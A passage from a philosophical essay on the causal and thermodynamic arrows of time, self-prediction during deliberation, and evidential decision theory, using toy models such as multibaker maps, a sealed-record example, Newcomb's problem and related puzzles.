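| 2 | copying | r₁ − 1 | r₁ − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | second step | r₁ + r₂ − 2 | r₁ − 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who knows the initial condition but sees nothing afterwards becomes less certain where the walker is. The entropy of its position is 0 bits at the start, 1.58 bits after the first step and 2.20 bits after the second. The memory keeps a record of the walker's position at time 1.

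In reverse, the events begin at time 3, with the walker at 0 and the memory holding 1. The walker's first backward step takes it to 1, the number in the memory, although the two systems do not interact during that step. Because the numbers match, the exclusive-or then clears the memory. The walker's last backward step returns it to its original position. The same thing happens for all nine combinations of r₁ and r₂.

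Ebtekar and Hutter call these coincidences "miracles". If the dice at time 3 were fresh, the walker would reach the number in the memory with probability 1/3 and then return to 0 with probability 1/3, so it would do both with probability 1/9. In a world with a thousand such pairs of systems, the probability that every pair did this would be 9⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. In fact it happens every time, because the used dice are still in the row and are correlated with the positions they produced. An observer who sees only coarse states cannot see the dice, and so cannot explain the agreement. A reversed film of a breaking vase looks equally strange, because shards far apart on the floor start moving toward each other at the same moment.

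The example also shows that the backward probabilities depend on the past. The second step is −1, 0 or 1 with probability 1/3 each, wherever the walker is. Reasoning backward, an observer who has not seen the memory can be certain that a walker now at 2 came from 1, while a walker now at 0 is equally likely to have come from −1, 0 or 1. If the walker had started at 1 instead of 0 and followed the same rule, a walker now at 2 would be equally likely to have come from 1 or from 2.

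### From hidden dice to entropy and records

The causal arrow in this world always points away from the moment at which the dice are fresh, regardless of how the times are numbered. Suppose we keep the coarse states of time 3, replace all the dice with fresh ones, and then run the inverse rules. The walker takes two more random steps instead of retracing its path, and can end up anywhere from −4 to 4. Ebtekar and Hutter compare this to trying to unstir a cup of coffee by moving the spoon backwards. Causes now come at later times than their effects, because the dice were fresh at time 3 and the rules ran backwards from there.

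The dice do not have to be perfectly uniform at that moment. Ebtekar and Hutter cite Ebtekar's (2021) proof that any reasonably smooth initial distribution is enough in the long run, because dice far along the row are nearly uniform anyway. The arrow may be unclear at first, but it then points away from the initial moment in both directions of time.

The second law of thermodynamics follows from this structure. It is a standard theorem that the entropy of a Markov chain's state cannot fall if every step is doubly stochastic, and the one-to-one rules guarantee that every step is. So entropy grows irreversibly because the underlying rules are reversible, which Ebtekar and Hutter find a little ironic. The theorem does not apply to the backward probabilities. In the example, the probability of having come from 1 is 1 for a walker now at 2, 1/2 for one at 1 and 1/3 for one at 0, and these add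 up to 11/6 instead of 1. (This is the entropy of the distribution that the initial condition generates, not the uncertainty of an observer who keeps watching.)

Records need a separate explanation. Ebtekar and Hutter define a record as a system whose coarse state at one time depends on another system's coarse state at some other time, whatever the other system's dynamics are. The memory in the example qualifies, because it would have copied the position correctly even if the walker had moved by different rules. A weather forecast is not a record, because its accuracy depends on the forecaster's model of the atmosphere. No system can be a record of the future in this sense. In the example, the walker uses fresh dice after its last contact with the memory, and these are independent of the memory's contents.

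The second law alone would not rule out records of the future. Two systems that never interact could become correlated while the entropy of each rose, and the total entropy could still go up. The causal structure rules this out by requiring correlated variables to have a common cause. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore treat the causal arrow as more basic than the thermodynamic one.

### Limits of the model

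Ebtekar and Hutter acknowledge that their dynamics are a toy model and that they can draw no firm conclusions from it about the real universe. They designed the shift to supply a fresh die at every event. Chaos or quantum effects might do this in real physics, but that is much less clear. The model's designer also chooses which systems interact and when. In a world where the same rule applies everywhere, as in a field theory, influences spread at the speed of light, and it is hard to keep any two systems isolated from each other for long.

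Interventions pose a more serious problem for an embedded agent. The graph gives the probabilities of what happens in this world, but a causal graph must also give the probabilities that would follow from do(a), and carrying out do(a) means replacing one of the rules. Ebtekar and Hutter admit that this is impossible from a global point of view, since nothing outside the world could replace a rule. Their model of the whole universe is therefore Bayesian but not causal. If somebody knew the complete microstate, even the probabilities would no longer distinguish one graph from another, because any set of arrows fits variables whose values are all certain.

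They argue that interventions still make sense for parts of the world. Someone who studies the memory and knows nothing about the walker can treat each possible position of the walker as an intervention on the memory. If the universe contains many copies of the memory, each next to a walker in a different position, all these interventions actually take place. Experiments rely on the same fact. An experimenter can set a control variable independently of its past because how the setting works depends only on local conditions.

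This defense seems right for a laboratory, and it gives the do-operation a physical meaning without breaking the laws. It does not show what would have happened in this very world if the walker had been somewhere else. To answer that, one has to change something, and Ebtekar and Hutter change the rule for one event, which leaves the entire past as it was. One could instead keep all the rules and change the hidden die. If r₁ had been 1 instead of 2, the walker would have been at 0 instead of 1 at time 1. All earlier coarse states would have been the same, but the microscopic past would have been different.

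### Screening off the macroscopic past

David Albert's account of causation keeps the laws fixed and lets the microscopic past vary. In the reconstruction given by Stradis (2022) in *Backward Causation*, an event x causes an event y if both occur and y would not have occurred without x. To find out what would have happened without x, one takes the possible microstate closest to the actual one among those in which x does not occur, then follows the laws forward or backward to the time of y.

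Nobody can do this with real microstates, so Albert estimates the answer with the Mentaculus, the theory that he and Loewer built around the Past Hypothesis. He starts from the present macrostate, altered only so that x does not occur. He spreads probability evenly over the microstates in this altered macrostate and discards those that did not come from the low-entropy beginning. He then follows the rest to the time of y and finds the proportion in which y occurs. If y actually occurred but almost never occurs in these alternatives, x probably caused it.

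Suppose someone has just walked across a beach. In the alternatives where they stayed at home, there are no footprints on the beach a minute later, so the walk caused the footprints. But the walk did not cause a volcanic eruption that happened a century ago. The same alternatives still contain the eruption's ash and newspaper reports about it, and given the world's low-entropy beginning, nearly all microstates with such traces had an eruption in their past.

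Ismael describes the same result as screening off. The present macrostate and the low-entropy past together fix every past event that has left a macroscopic record. Once both are given, learning about someone's local act does not change the probability of any of these events. The far future has no such special condition, so the same act can change the probabilities of later events. In her view, the effects of an action are the records it will leave.

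Ismael also checks that the definition of an intervention does not produce the asymmetry by itself. An intervention normally cuts a variable off from its earlier causes. One can instead cut it off from later variables, change its value and look for differences in the past. None appear as long as the low-entropy beginning stays fixed. Judea Pearl, who developed the do-operation, held that causal direction comes from our choice of which variables to treat as set from outside the model. Ismael considers this incomplete, because the low-entropy beginning is a fact about the world, not an investigator's choice.

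In the sealed-record example, U is 1 in every microstate with R = 1, whether the agent performs A = 1 or A = 0, so the record screens off the act from U. But the agent has not seen the record, and for an agent that leaves R out, A = 1 is still evidence that U = 1. Ismael's argument concerns the macrostate that an agent could in principle survey, and she acknowledges that no real agent knows all of it. The present macrostate can therefore screen off the act from the past even when the agent still treats the act as evidence about the past.

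### Which arrow comes first?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Arrow of Time* uses the name "taxonomy problem" for the question of which asymmetries in time explain the others. Ebtekar and Hutter derive the growth of entropy and the existence of records from causal structure, while Albert, Loewer and Ismael derive records and causal direction from the universe's low-entropy beginning.

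The two accounts are closer than they sound. Albert's uniform distribution over the initial macrostate plays the same role as the fresh dice, since it makes the microscopic details independent of anything visible. The multibaker maps also need something like a low-entropy beginning, because fresh dice produce a causal arrow only if the coarse states start out of equilibrium. Suppose there are finitely many coarse states and they also start out uniform and independent. Then every microstate is equally likely, and remains so under one-to-one rules. The used dice stay independent of the coarse states, so the backward probabilities are as local as the forward ones and there is no causal arrow. Like the registers in the sealed-record example, a memory that did not start blank would reveal nothing about the walker.

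In *The Causal Second Law*, Gyenis (2026) links causation to entropy without assuming randomness or a Past Hypothesis. He considers regularities such as a burning match and flammable material on the floor of a house leading to a burned-down house. He assumes that each description of a cause or effect corresponds to a set of microstates, and that the laws preserve the volume of any set of microstates, as those of classical mechanics do. A regularity is robust if almost all the microstates that realize the cause evolve, within a characteristic time, into microstates that realize the effect. Because volume is preserved, the effect's set must be at least as large as the part of the cause's set that evolves into it. If the causal entropy of a description is the volume of its set, it cannot decrease from a robust cause to its effect.

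The set of physical states that counts as the effect is strictly larger than the set for any one cause when several distinct causes lead to the same effect. A lighter or an electrical spark can burn the house down as well as a match can, so the set for "burned-down house" has to include the results of all three. In one of Gyenis's diagrams, each of two possible causes covers 4 cells of a grid and the effect covers 36. The set for "burned-down house" is then too large for a burned-down house to be a robust cause of a burning match. How much larger the effect's set is depends on how finely a science describes things, but once those descriptions are fixed, it does not depend on anyone's beliefs.

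This theorem shows that causal regularities between large-scale descriptions involve a form of entropy, whether or not the subject is heat. It does not explain why causes come first. Volumes stay the same in both directions of time, so the proof would work equally well for a regularity that ran from later states to earlier ones. Gyenis treats an increase in entropy from cause to effect as distinct from an increase over time, and argues that his law does not imply a causal arrow of time.

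*Reconciling Causality and Non-Equilibrium Thermodynamics with Hamiltonian Causal Models* (Rancati, Welling and Locatello, 2026) ties the direction of cause and effect to the thermodynamic arrow of time. In its models, each observed variable exchanges energy with its own unobserved heat bath. The Hamiltonian, a function that gives the total energy, determines how everything moves. An intervention changes a setting in this function, such as how strongly one variable pulls on another, but keeps the form of the equations of motion. One variable affects another if two different schedules of settings for the first would give different probabilities for the whole path of the second.

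Rancati and colleagues detect such effects through entropy production, which measures how much a process differs statistically from its reversal. In their experiments on controlled dynamical systems, it revealed effects that comparisons of the final states missed. Their approach makes the physics of an intervention much clearer than simply setting a variable to a value does. But the settings still come from an operator outside the modeled system, so Ebtekar and Hutter's difficulty about the universe as a whole remains. Rancati and colleagues also assume that the heat baths start out independent of one another, an assumption that plays the same role as the fresh dice in the multibaker maps.

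### Could an act influence the past?

On Albert's account, records keep past events from depending on present acts, so an event that left no records may depend on what someone does now. Stradis discusses an example from Douglas Kutach. Suppose that Atlantis existed but left no trace, and that someone has just kept their fingers still. If they had clicked their fingers, the world would still contain no trace of Atlantis, and almost all microstates that fit that description have no Atlantis in their past. So by Albert's test, keeping the fingers still caused Atlantis to exist.

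Albert accepts this consequence. He points out that nobody could notice such a case, because without any records of Atlantis everyone would be right to think it never existed. Stradis replies that the cases would still be far too common. For example, a carp splashed in the Yangtze during the Tang dynasty, and presumably no trace of the splash remains. The past is full of such events, and almost anything anyone does now would count as a cause of them.

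He proposes that the traces still exist. The splash makes a wave and perhaps startles a heron, each of these leaves further traces, and so on. Which traces form depends on microscopic background conditions, so the later ones look random and nobody can recognize them as traces of a splash. If they do still exist, almost every past event has records, and backward causation is as rare as people think. This saves Albert's account, but it depends on a claim about distant traces that would be very hard to test.

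Adlam (2023), in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Influence is Not Statistical*, thinks statistics alone cannot explain why we don't influence the past. If only statistics prevented us, physicists who manipulate single particles should be able to influence the past at least slightly. No experiment has clearly shown such an influence, and mainstream physical theories do not allow signals to travel backward in time. One could reply, as Albert does, that the influence exists but leaves no evidence. Adlam grants that this is coherent but considers it extreme, because it requires a whole realm of hidden processes.

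A better reply is to distinguish dependence from signaling. In the multibaker example, if the walker had been at 0 instead of 1 at time 1 under the same rules, r₁ would have been 1 instead of 2 from the beginning. In this sense, the microscopic past depends on the later event. But nobody can see r₁ before the walker uses it, so nobody can use this dependence to send a message or detect it in an experiment.

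Adlam's main argument is that the ban on channels into the past cannot be only statistical, because a contradiction cannot have even a small chance of occurring. Suppose one channel carries a bit into the future and another carries a bit into the past. If someone joined them into a loop and flipped the bit before it entered the first channel again, a 0 would have to be a 1 at the same place and time. A statistical ban would leave some small chance of building this loop.

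Unreliable channels do not change the conclusion much. If each channel normally copies its bit correctly 99 percent of the time, the loop is consistent whenever exactly one of them fails. But one would then have to fail in every loop. Their reliability inside loops would be 50 percent, so over many loops they could no longer count as the same channels.

Adlam concludes that the processes in our world obey a rule she calls consistent chaining. The output of a process that carries signals toward the future can be an input only to other processes that do the same. A decision is a process of this kind, with memories as inputs and an act as output. An agent can therefore use its acts to influence only what lies on the opposite side of the decision from its memories. She bases the rule on what physicists have observed, not on logic alone, because strange accidents could also prevent every contradiction.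 She leaves aside branching worlds and spacetimes with loops in time.

A defender of the statistical account can answer that contradictions cannot arise anyway, because under deterministic laws each microstate has exactly one history, and a history cannot contradict itself. The account only needs to explain why agents find so many ways to affect the future and no usable way to affect the past. Adlam would say that the failure of every attempted loop then looks like a coincidence. Her rule does explain why no such attempt gets started.

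But her rule does not determine a direction in time. Reversing every process in a consistent chain leaves the chain consistent, and she accepts that memories and decisions have no objective order apart from the agent's own perspective. She also thinks thermodynamics probably explains why there are agents who remember only one direction in time. Consistent chaining could therefore be exact even if the direction of the chains is statistical.

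## Can an agent predict its own choice and still choose?

An agent that remembers the past and acts on the future also has to predict the future, including its own next act. In the sealed-record example, the agent's prior gives A = 1 a probability of 0.5. Some philosophers think an agent cannot rationally assign a probability to its own act while it is still deciding what to do. If they are right, no agent that deliberates can have a fully Bayesian prior.

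The slogan for this view, "deliberation crowds out prediction", comes from Isaac Levi. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek rejects the view and points out that it is broader than the slogan suggests. It implies that someone choosing between red and white wine would be irrational to give red a probability of 1/2 or 2/3, even though neither is a definite forecast. It applies only to an agent's own options, and only during deliberation, so the waiter can assign a probability to the diner's order, and the diner could have done so that morning.

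### Betting on one's own act

Measuring degrees of belief by bets goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. If an agent's probability for rain is 0.3, its fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is 30 cents. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, explains that Levi relies on a stronger claim, that an agent has a probability for something only if it has a fair price for such tickets.

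Suppose the ticket pays $1 if the agent performs A, which it already prefers to the alternative. The agent can buy the ticket and then perform A, so any price below $1 gives it a sure profit. The ticket's fair price is therefore $1, so the agent's probability is 1 for A and 0 for the alternative. Levi concludes that an agent that assigns probabilities to its options is left with nothing to decide.

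Wolfgang Spohn uses bets to argue that agents have no probabilities for their own acts. Suppose act A is worth $5 less to the agent than act B. The agent will accept a bet on A, and perform A, whenever the prize exceeds the price by more than $5. It will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $66, but it will not pay $1 for a ticket that pays $5. For a bet on rain, the highest ratio of price to prize that the agent would accept measures its probability of rain. For the bet on A, the agent accepts a ratio of 0.91 and refuses one of 0.2, so the ratio does not measure a probability.

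Both arguments rely on the premise that probabilities are betting rates. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Hájek reject it because offering an agent a bet on an act gives the agent a reason to perform the act. The agent may have thought A unlikely until someone offered it money to do A. James Joyce adds that Levi's procedure measures the agent's probability only at the end of deliberation, when everyone agrees that it should be 1. Rabinowicz also notes that Spohn's argument would rule out probabilities for acts the agent will perform next week, though most defenders of the view allow them. The two original arguments show that bets are a bad way to measure these probabilities, but the probabilities may still exist.

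According to Liu and Price (2018), in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, much of this dispute is about words. The slogan is true if a degree of belief is whatever Ramsey's betting procedure would measure, but his model can easily be extended to make the slogan false. They think Joyce's disagreement with the tradition comes from how he uses words such as "intention" and "belief".

### What happens if acts have no probabilities

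Spohn also argued that probabilities for acts have no use, because an agent chooses the act it likes most, however probable that act is. This is true in Savage's tables, where only states have probabilities. Rabinowicz suggests one modest use for them, since an agent can save time by thinking less about options it will probably reject. Joyce gives a more important use. An agent regards an act as under its control if it believes that deciding on the act would bring it about, and Joyce argues that an agent with the probabilities this belief requires must also have a probability for the act.

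An embedded agent has a further reason to assign probabilities to its own acts, because leaving one out affects many other probabilities. Hájek gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he believes his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he cannot have one for her being worried either.

In the sealed-record example, U and N determine the act, so an agent with a probability for every combination of U and N also has a probability for A = 1. It could avoid having one only by giving up some of its probabilities for the physical world around it.

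Hájek also points out a conflict with conditioning. If an agent has a probability for its act, loses it when deliberation starts and gets one back when deliberation ends, neither change comes from conditioning on evidence. People also do seem to assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating. Someone torn between two job offers may think they are more likely to accept one after the dean raises its salary by $10,000, while still undecided.

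Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, replies that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the view. She asks how an agent can rationally take account of evidence about what it is likely to do. For example, a runner deciding whether to enter a marathon may have good evidence that she would give up even if she decided to run. Ignoring this evidence would be irrational, but if she simply accepts it, she treats her own effort as something to forecast. Herrmann thinks such cases show only that the runner partly controls whether she runs. That seems right, and an act she only partly controls can still have a probability.

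### When the agent knows its own rule

Levi's best argument, which does not rely on bets, concerns an agent that knows its own decision rule and is certain that it will follow that rule. This agent must give probability zero to every act the rule rejects. Levi adds that an act with probability zero is no longer available to the agent. The only available acts are then the ones the rule approves, so the rule excludes none of them and cannot guide the agent. Frederic Schick showed that the agent only needs to know its own rule, whatever the rule is, and does not have to believe it is rational.

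Joyce and Hájek reject the step from "I certainly won't" to "I can't". Hájek says he could be certain of choosing the red wine and still be able to choose the white. For Joyce, the agent's evidence about its act comes from its own decision, so the agent could change this evidence by changing its mind. Herrmann objects that this gives the agent a power it is certain it will never use.

Ordinary ability does not seem to depend on probability in the way Levi needs. Someone can be certain that they will leave a cup on the table and still know that it would rise if they decided to lift it. But this knowledge is about what would happen if they decided differently, which a list of microstates and their probabilities does not contain. A fully Bayesian agent can only look at the microstates in which it does lift the cup, and there may be none with positive probability.

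This happens in the sealed-record example once the agent really chooses. Until now, the prior has treated the act as a register that follows U and N. But an agent that ranks its acts uses only its prior and the payoffs, and it can see neither U nor N. It therefore does the same calculation in all 20 microstates and gets the same answer, say A = 0. The original prior, in which A = 1 in half of the microstates, was wrong about the agent. In a corrected prior, A = 0 in every microstate, and the forecast for the other act is

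P(R=1 | A=1) = P(R=1 and A=1) / P(A=1) = 0/0.

EDT can no longer compare the two acts, because it has a value for only one of them. If the rule had picked A = 1, the value of A = 0 would be missing instead. CDT has the same problem if it takes P(e | s, a) from the prior. It can avoid the problem only if someone separately specifies how the world would respond to each act, for example that R copies U whatever the agent does. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find the same difficulty in any deterministic environment, because a sufficiently accurate description of that environment gives probability zero to every act the agent will not perform.

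### Small random trembles

One fix is to assume that the agent occasionally slips. Suppose it intends A = 0 but performs A = 1 when N = 0. Two of the 20 microstates now have A = 1, one with U = 1 and one with U = 0.

| Prior | P(A=1) | P(U=1 given A=1) | P(U=1 given A=0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, where A follows U unless N = 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Corrected, where A is always 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.5 |
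| Corrected, with a tremble when N = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both acts now have an expected payoff, which is 0.5 × $10 + $1 = $6 for A = 0 and 0.5 × $10 = $5 for A = 1. A = 0 has the higher expected payoff, which agrees with the assumption that the agent normally performs it. Trembles can be as rare as we like. If N ran from 0 to 999 instead of 0 to 9, the probability of A = 1 would be 0.001, but the expected payoffs would not change.

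Soares and Fallenstein find adding uncertainty in this way unsatisfactory, and they argue that a positive probability is not enough anyway. They imagine an agent that almost always performs a worse act and performs the best one only when cosmic rays hit it. When this agent conditions on performing the best act, it learns that cosmic rays have damaged it. It would then pay a large sum to have itself reset. The best act is therefore evidence of damage and expense, so the agent may rank the worse act higher.

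A small change to the sealed-record example shows how this happens. Suppose the agent normally performs A = 1, but a cosmic ray strike (N = 0) damages it and makes it perform A = 0. The damage costs $3 to repair whatever the agent does. Given A = 1, the agent is undamaged and expects $5. Given A = 0, it is certainly damaged and expects $5 + $1 − $3 = $3. It therefore ranks A = 1 higher and keeps performing it, although A = 0 would pay $1 more for every combination of U and N. Making cosmic rays rarer does not help, because A = 0 still happens only when one has struck.

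Trembles thus let the agent compare actions, but the comparison is reliable only if the trembles are independent of everything else that affects the payoff. Whoever adds them to the prior has to know which correlations to leave out, which is causal knowledge.

Herrmann gets the uncertainty from evidence that has not arrived yet. Suppose the agent thinks the two acts are equally likely to earn the extra $1, and will learn which one does before it chooses. Each act then has a probability of 0.5 without any tremble. When the agent learns that A = 0 earns the extra $1, A = 0 becomes more valuable and more probable. Herrmann calls this pattern desirability tracking. He proposes that an agent sees something as under its control when its probabilities follow its preferences as it learns.

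Herrmann's account describes deliberation well, and it fits a fully Bayesian agent because all the changes come from conditioning. But once the last piece of evidence has arrived, the rejected act again has probability zero and no defined value. Herrmann accepts that the agent is then certain of its act, and that it could never really have done otherwise. His account shows that an agent can predict itself and deliberate while it still has something to learn, but it doesn't explain how the agent makes a final comparison when nothing is left to learn.

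### Predictions that change the act

Even an agent with plenty of information may be unable to predict itself if its predictions affect what it does. Ismael's *The Open Universe* describes a computer that answers questions about the physical world. If someone asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no", it will be wrong whether it displays "yes" or "no", although another computer could answer correctly. In another example, a person bets on the position of a switch, but the switch must receive the prediction first, and it then does the opposite. More information would not help in either case, because giving the answer makes it false.

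Ismael thinks an embedded agent is in a similar position with respect to its future. Someone may deliberate all night and choose the cautious option, then angrily do the opposite when their partner says, "I knew you'd do that." Until the last moment, the agent can act against any prediction it knows about, so its beliefs about its own future are unstable. It cannot upset its beliefs about the past in the same way, because acts leave records only in their future. This asymmetry comes from thermodynamics, since self-reference alone would not distinguish past from future.

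How unstable these beliefs are depends on the agent. A prediction can also help bring about what it predicts, as when an influential analyst's forecast drives up a share price. If the agent in the sealed-record example wants the extra dollar and predicts that it will perform A = 0, the prediction gives it no reason to change its mind. The switch makes every prediction revealed to it false, yet it doesn't choose anything. The instability therefore limits prediction but does not by itself show that the agent has a choice.

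*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the related claim that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do in a given state, even with full information about the state and the agent, and even if the agent does not decide at random. In a deterministic world this cannot be true of every observer, because someone who knows both U and N and says nothing to the agent can predict its act with certainty.

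Ismael also argues that most evidence about what an agent will do bears on its act only through its decision. Once the agent has decided, the decision screens off this evidence, so the evidence makes no further difference. The agent therefore can't use its own history as a substitute for deciding. Some influences, such as hunger or weakness of will, bypass the decision. This is why people can decide to stop gambling and then carry on, and why the marathon runner should take her record of giving up seriously. But where the act depends on the decision, the argument explains why deliberation is needed even when earlier events determine its result. This supports choice in the modest sense, in which the agent's comparison determines its act, though it does not provide a value for an act with probability zero.

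Ismael denies that the open future is only a matter of ignorance. She argues from relativity that even complete microscopic knowledge of everything that could have influenced the agent so far would leave many futures possible, because the future also depends on distant events whose effects have not yet reached the agent. This limits what an embedded agent could find out. But a prior over the microstates of the whole world gives those distant events probabilities too, so for a fully Bayesian agent they are one more thing it does not know.

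### Options without causes

When people choose, they usually consider what would follow from each option and ignore what would have caused them to choose it, as if choices were interventions from outside the world. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, gives the example of Jack, who can take the bus into town for £2 or hire a limousine and driver for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody thinks this is a reason for him to hire it. We know that choices have causes, and even what they are in Jack's case, but we leave them out when we judge what he should do.

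Deterministic laws make this harder to understand. Schwarz imagines Jocasta, who believes that certain deterministic laws hold. Someone asks her whether they do, and since she wants to tell the truth, she says "yes". To see why this was the right choice, we have to consider what would have happened if she had said "no". If her past stays the same, then the laws must be different, and "no" would have been true. If the laws stay the same, then the past must be different, which causes similar trouble when the question is about the past. And if both stay the same, she can only say "yes". (Causal decision theorists have to decide which of these to give up.)

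Schwarz explains the habit by considering how to design a robot. Electrical signals move its limbs, and a central processor decides which signals to send. He would give the robot basic commands, such as X₂, as its options, and a database of what tends to follow each one. The database might record that X₂ raises the left arm unless something blocks it. Making "raise the left arm" itself an option would be a mistake, because the same signal presses the arm against a wall if one is in the way. Choosing X₂ normally sends a current down a particular wire, but X₂ does not stand for the current or any other physical event.

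By design, the database contains nothing about what causes the commands. If it did, the robot might choose X₂ merely because it preferred the past that would have led to X₂. From the robot's point of view, all its commands are always available and none of them has a cause. Schwarz suspects that people evolved to work in roughly this way. On his account, the picture of choices as uncaused interventions is a useful fiction. The robot represents its options this way, but its choices have ordinary physical causes.

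The design shows that choice in the modest sense is possible in a deterministic world. The robot compares several commands, and the result determines how it moves. Its commands are logically independent of physical events, so nothing it believes about its own wiring can rule one of them out. This avoids the zero-probability problem, but it does so by leaving the robot's choices out of its model of physics. If the robot identified each command with a current and had a prior over the currents, it would again assign probabilities to its commands, including zeros. Schwarz acknowledges that the only correct alternative may be to represent agents as physical systems. This would make decisions far harder to calculate, and he doesn't know how an agent could deliberate in that way.

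### Unpredictability without probabilities

The arguments so far assume that an act has a probability, at least for an observer who is not the agent. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson considers whether an act might have no probability. Economists call uncertainty "Knightian" when no one can reliably express it as a probability. Aaronson says a physical system has Knightian freedom if nobody outside it could reliably predict what it will do, even probabilistically, by any method that obeys the laws of physics and leaves the system intact.

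A radioactive atom does not have this freedom because quantum mechanics gives exact probabilities for when it will decay, even though nobody can predict the moment. The weather arguably does not have it either, because forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities despite the chaos in the atmosphere. Aaronson regards it as an open scientific question whether human brains have it. They might have it because chaos in the brain magnifies details of the universe's initial state that nobody could have measured, or because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from copying a brain accurately enough to predict it. He argues only that the idea is sensible and testable. It would be false if outsiders could predict people as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator.

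Aaronson considers Knightian unpredictability necessary for free will but not sufficient. A system could be unpredictable in this way without comparing any options. He divides free will into two parts, being free from outside constraint and being willed by the agent, and considers the second outside the scope of science.

It also fits badly with a fully Bayesian prior, which gives every act a probability. An agent whose acts were free in Aaronson's sense could still assign 0.5 to each of two options, but no one, including the agent, would have grounds for treating that number as reliable.

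Choice probably does not require even this much. Aaronson imagines a machine that predicts all of Alice's future choices, or gives accurate probabilities where physics allows nothing better, and lets her check the predictions afterwards. He does not think Alice would have free will if such a machine existed, although he accepts that she could have it in a world governed entirely by mechanical laws. But she would still be choosing in the modest sense, because her act depends on how she compares her options. She sees the predictions only after she has acted, so they cannot affect her deliberation. If she had compared her options differently, the machine would have had to make a different prediction to be right.

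## What does evidential decision theory tell such an agent to do?

A fully Bayesian agent that follows EDT compares its acts using only its prior and its utilities. For each act a, it keeps the microstates in which it performs a, rescales their probabilities and averages the utility:

V(a) = Σ P(w) u(w) / P(a), summing over the microstates w in which the agent performs a.

The agent then performs the act with the highest V. Calculating V requires no causal graph and no list of factors that the act cannot influence. An outside observer with the same prior would use the same formula to forecast the agent's earnings after learning what it did. Under EDT, the agent likewise treats its own act as evidence about the world.

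In the sealed-record example, the agent performs A = 1 in ten microstates. It earns $10 in nine of them and nothing in the tenth, so V(A=1) = $90/10 = $9. In the ten microstates with A = 0, it earns $1 nine times and $11 once, so V(A=0) = $20/10 = $2. EDT therefore recommends A = 1.

The agent believes that U is usually 1 in the microstates where it performs A = 1. It does not have to believe that performing A = 1 would make U equal 1. It knows that R copied U before it acted, and that A = 0 pays $1 more whatever U is. The expected payment for the record is $9 given A = 1 and $1 given A = 0, and EDT weighs this $8 difference against the $1 the agent gives up by performing A = 1.

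Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, has the same structure. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one. Everitt and colleagues calculate V for a predictor that is wrong 1 percent of the time, and get $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. EDT would recommend taking one box even if the predictor were right only 50.1 percent of the time. In the sealed-record example, the act has to match U more than 55 percent of the time for EDT to recommend A = 1.

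These figures for the sealed record use the original prior. That prior is wrong about an agent that consults only its prior and the payoffs, because such an agent does the same thing in every microstate. The figures can apply only if U also influences the act by some other route, such as the agent's desires, its attention or its hand. Everitt and colleagues allow for something like this. Their agents plan with deterministic policies, but the environment contains the agent and might modify its algorithm, so the agent may not do what it planned. How U influences the act matters a great deal for EDT.

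### When the act is no longer news

EDT usually gives ordinary advice, because an act that tends to cause a good result is also evidence of that result. For example, aspirin tends to end headaches, so taking it is evidence that the headache will end. An agent's act can also be correlated with the past, but once the agent conditions on the available records, the act usually gives no further evidence about the macroscopic past.

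In the sealed-record example, this happens if the agent can read R before it acts. If R = 1, ten microstates remain, and U = 1 in all of them, so the agent compares $10 for A = 1 with $11 for A = 0. If R = 0, it compares $0 for A = 1 with $1 for A = 0. EDT now recommends A = 0 whether R is 0 or 1.

An agent that follows EDT may prefer to avoid information if it foresees how it would act on it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An agent that follows EDT pays, because it knows that it would take both boxes after seeing inside, and that the opaque box would therefore probably be empty. Isaacs and Levinstein do not consider this the worst problem for EDT, because paying at least prevents a later choice that the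 agent now considers a mistake.

### Managing the news

David Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". The record already shows 0 or 1, and the agent gives up a dollar only to be more optimistic about which one it shows. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the problem to spurious correlations, such as the one that made the best act look bad in their cosmic-ray example.

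Everitt and colleagues illustrate the objection with a parasite that makes people sick and fond of cats. Half the population has it. Infected people pet a kitten with probability 0.8, healthy people with probability 0.2. Sickness lowers utility by 10 and petting the kitten raises it by 1. Petting is better by one unit whether or not the agent is infected, but V is −7 for petting the kitten and −2 for not petting it, so an agent following EDT leaves the kitten alone.

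Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it. Philosophers still disagree about the correct choice in that problem, and some other theories recommend taking one box for reasons unrelated to the news that choice brings. Under functional decision theory, for example, the agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output, and the predictor's forecast depends on that procedure.

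In a different case they offer, kidnappers have flipped a fair coin and will free John if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes green for heads or red for tails, with 90 percent reliability. After a red flash, John can pay $1 to make sure any later flash is red too, and then the kidnappers erase his memory. John now sees a red flash, doesn't know which round it is, and is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

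If John doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he does pay, both flashes may be red, in which case the second adds no information and the probability is still 0.9. Or this may be the second round after a green flash, in which case the two flashes cancel out and the probability is 0.5. His overall probability is therefore between 0.5 and 0.9, or about 0.87 on one common way of dividing belief between the rounds. Under EDT he should pay, even though the coin has already landed, he has no later decision to protect, and paying only makes the light less informative.

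This result depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know what time it is. Some philosophers hold that when he sees a red flash, he learns only that at least one of the flashes is red. His probability of torture is then about 0.84 whether he pays or not, so under EDT he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their argument fails on this view.

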